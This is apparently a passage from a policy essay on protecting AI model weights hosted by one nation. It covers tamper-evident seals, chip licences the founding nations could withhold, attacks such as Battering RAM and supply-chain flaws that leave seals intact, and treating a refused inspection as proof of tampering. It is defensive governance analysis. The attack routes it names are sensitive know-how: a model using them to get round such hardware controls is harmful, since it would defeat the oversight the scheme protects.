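Detecting the theft could still limit what the host does with its copy, because using the model on a national scale requires data centres. If nearly all of the host's chips needed licences, the founders could respond to a broken seal by withholding the licences. The host could then run the stolen model only on unlicensed chips it had hidden or bought elsewhere. Tamper-evident seals on the weights are therefore much more useful when the founders also control the chips.

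Some attacks would leave the seals intact. Battering RAM leaves no trace in the machine, so any evidence of it would have to come from cameras and sealed enclosures around the machine. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, because a flaw inserted during design or manufacture would reach every chip in a production run. The main designers of these chips are American companies, so the other founders would want their own experts to examine the designs and cut open a random sample of the finished chips.

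A host that seizes a site can also keep inspectors out. The founders could prepare for this by treating a refused inspection as proof of tampering and issuing each licence only after the latest inspection had taken place. Chips at a site closed to inspectors would then stop working without anyone having to prove what had happened inside.
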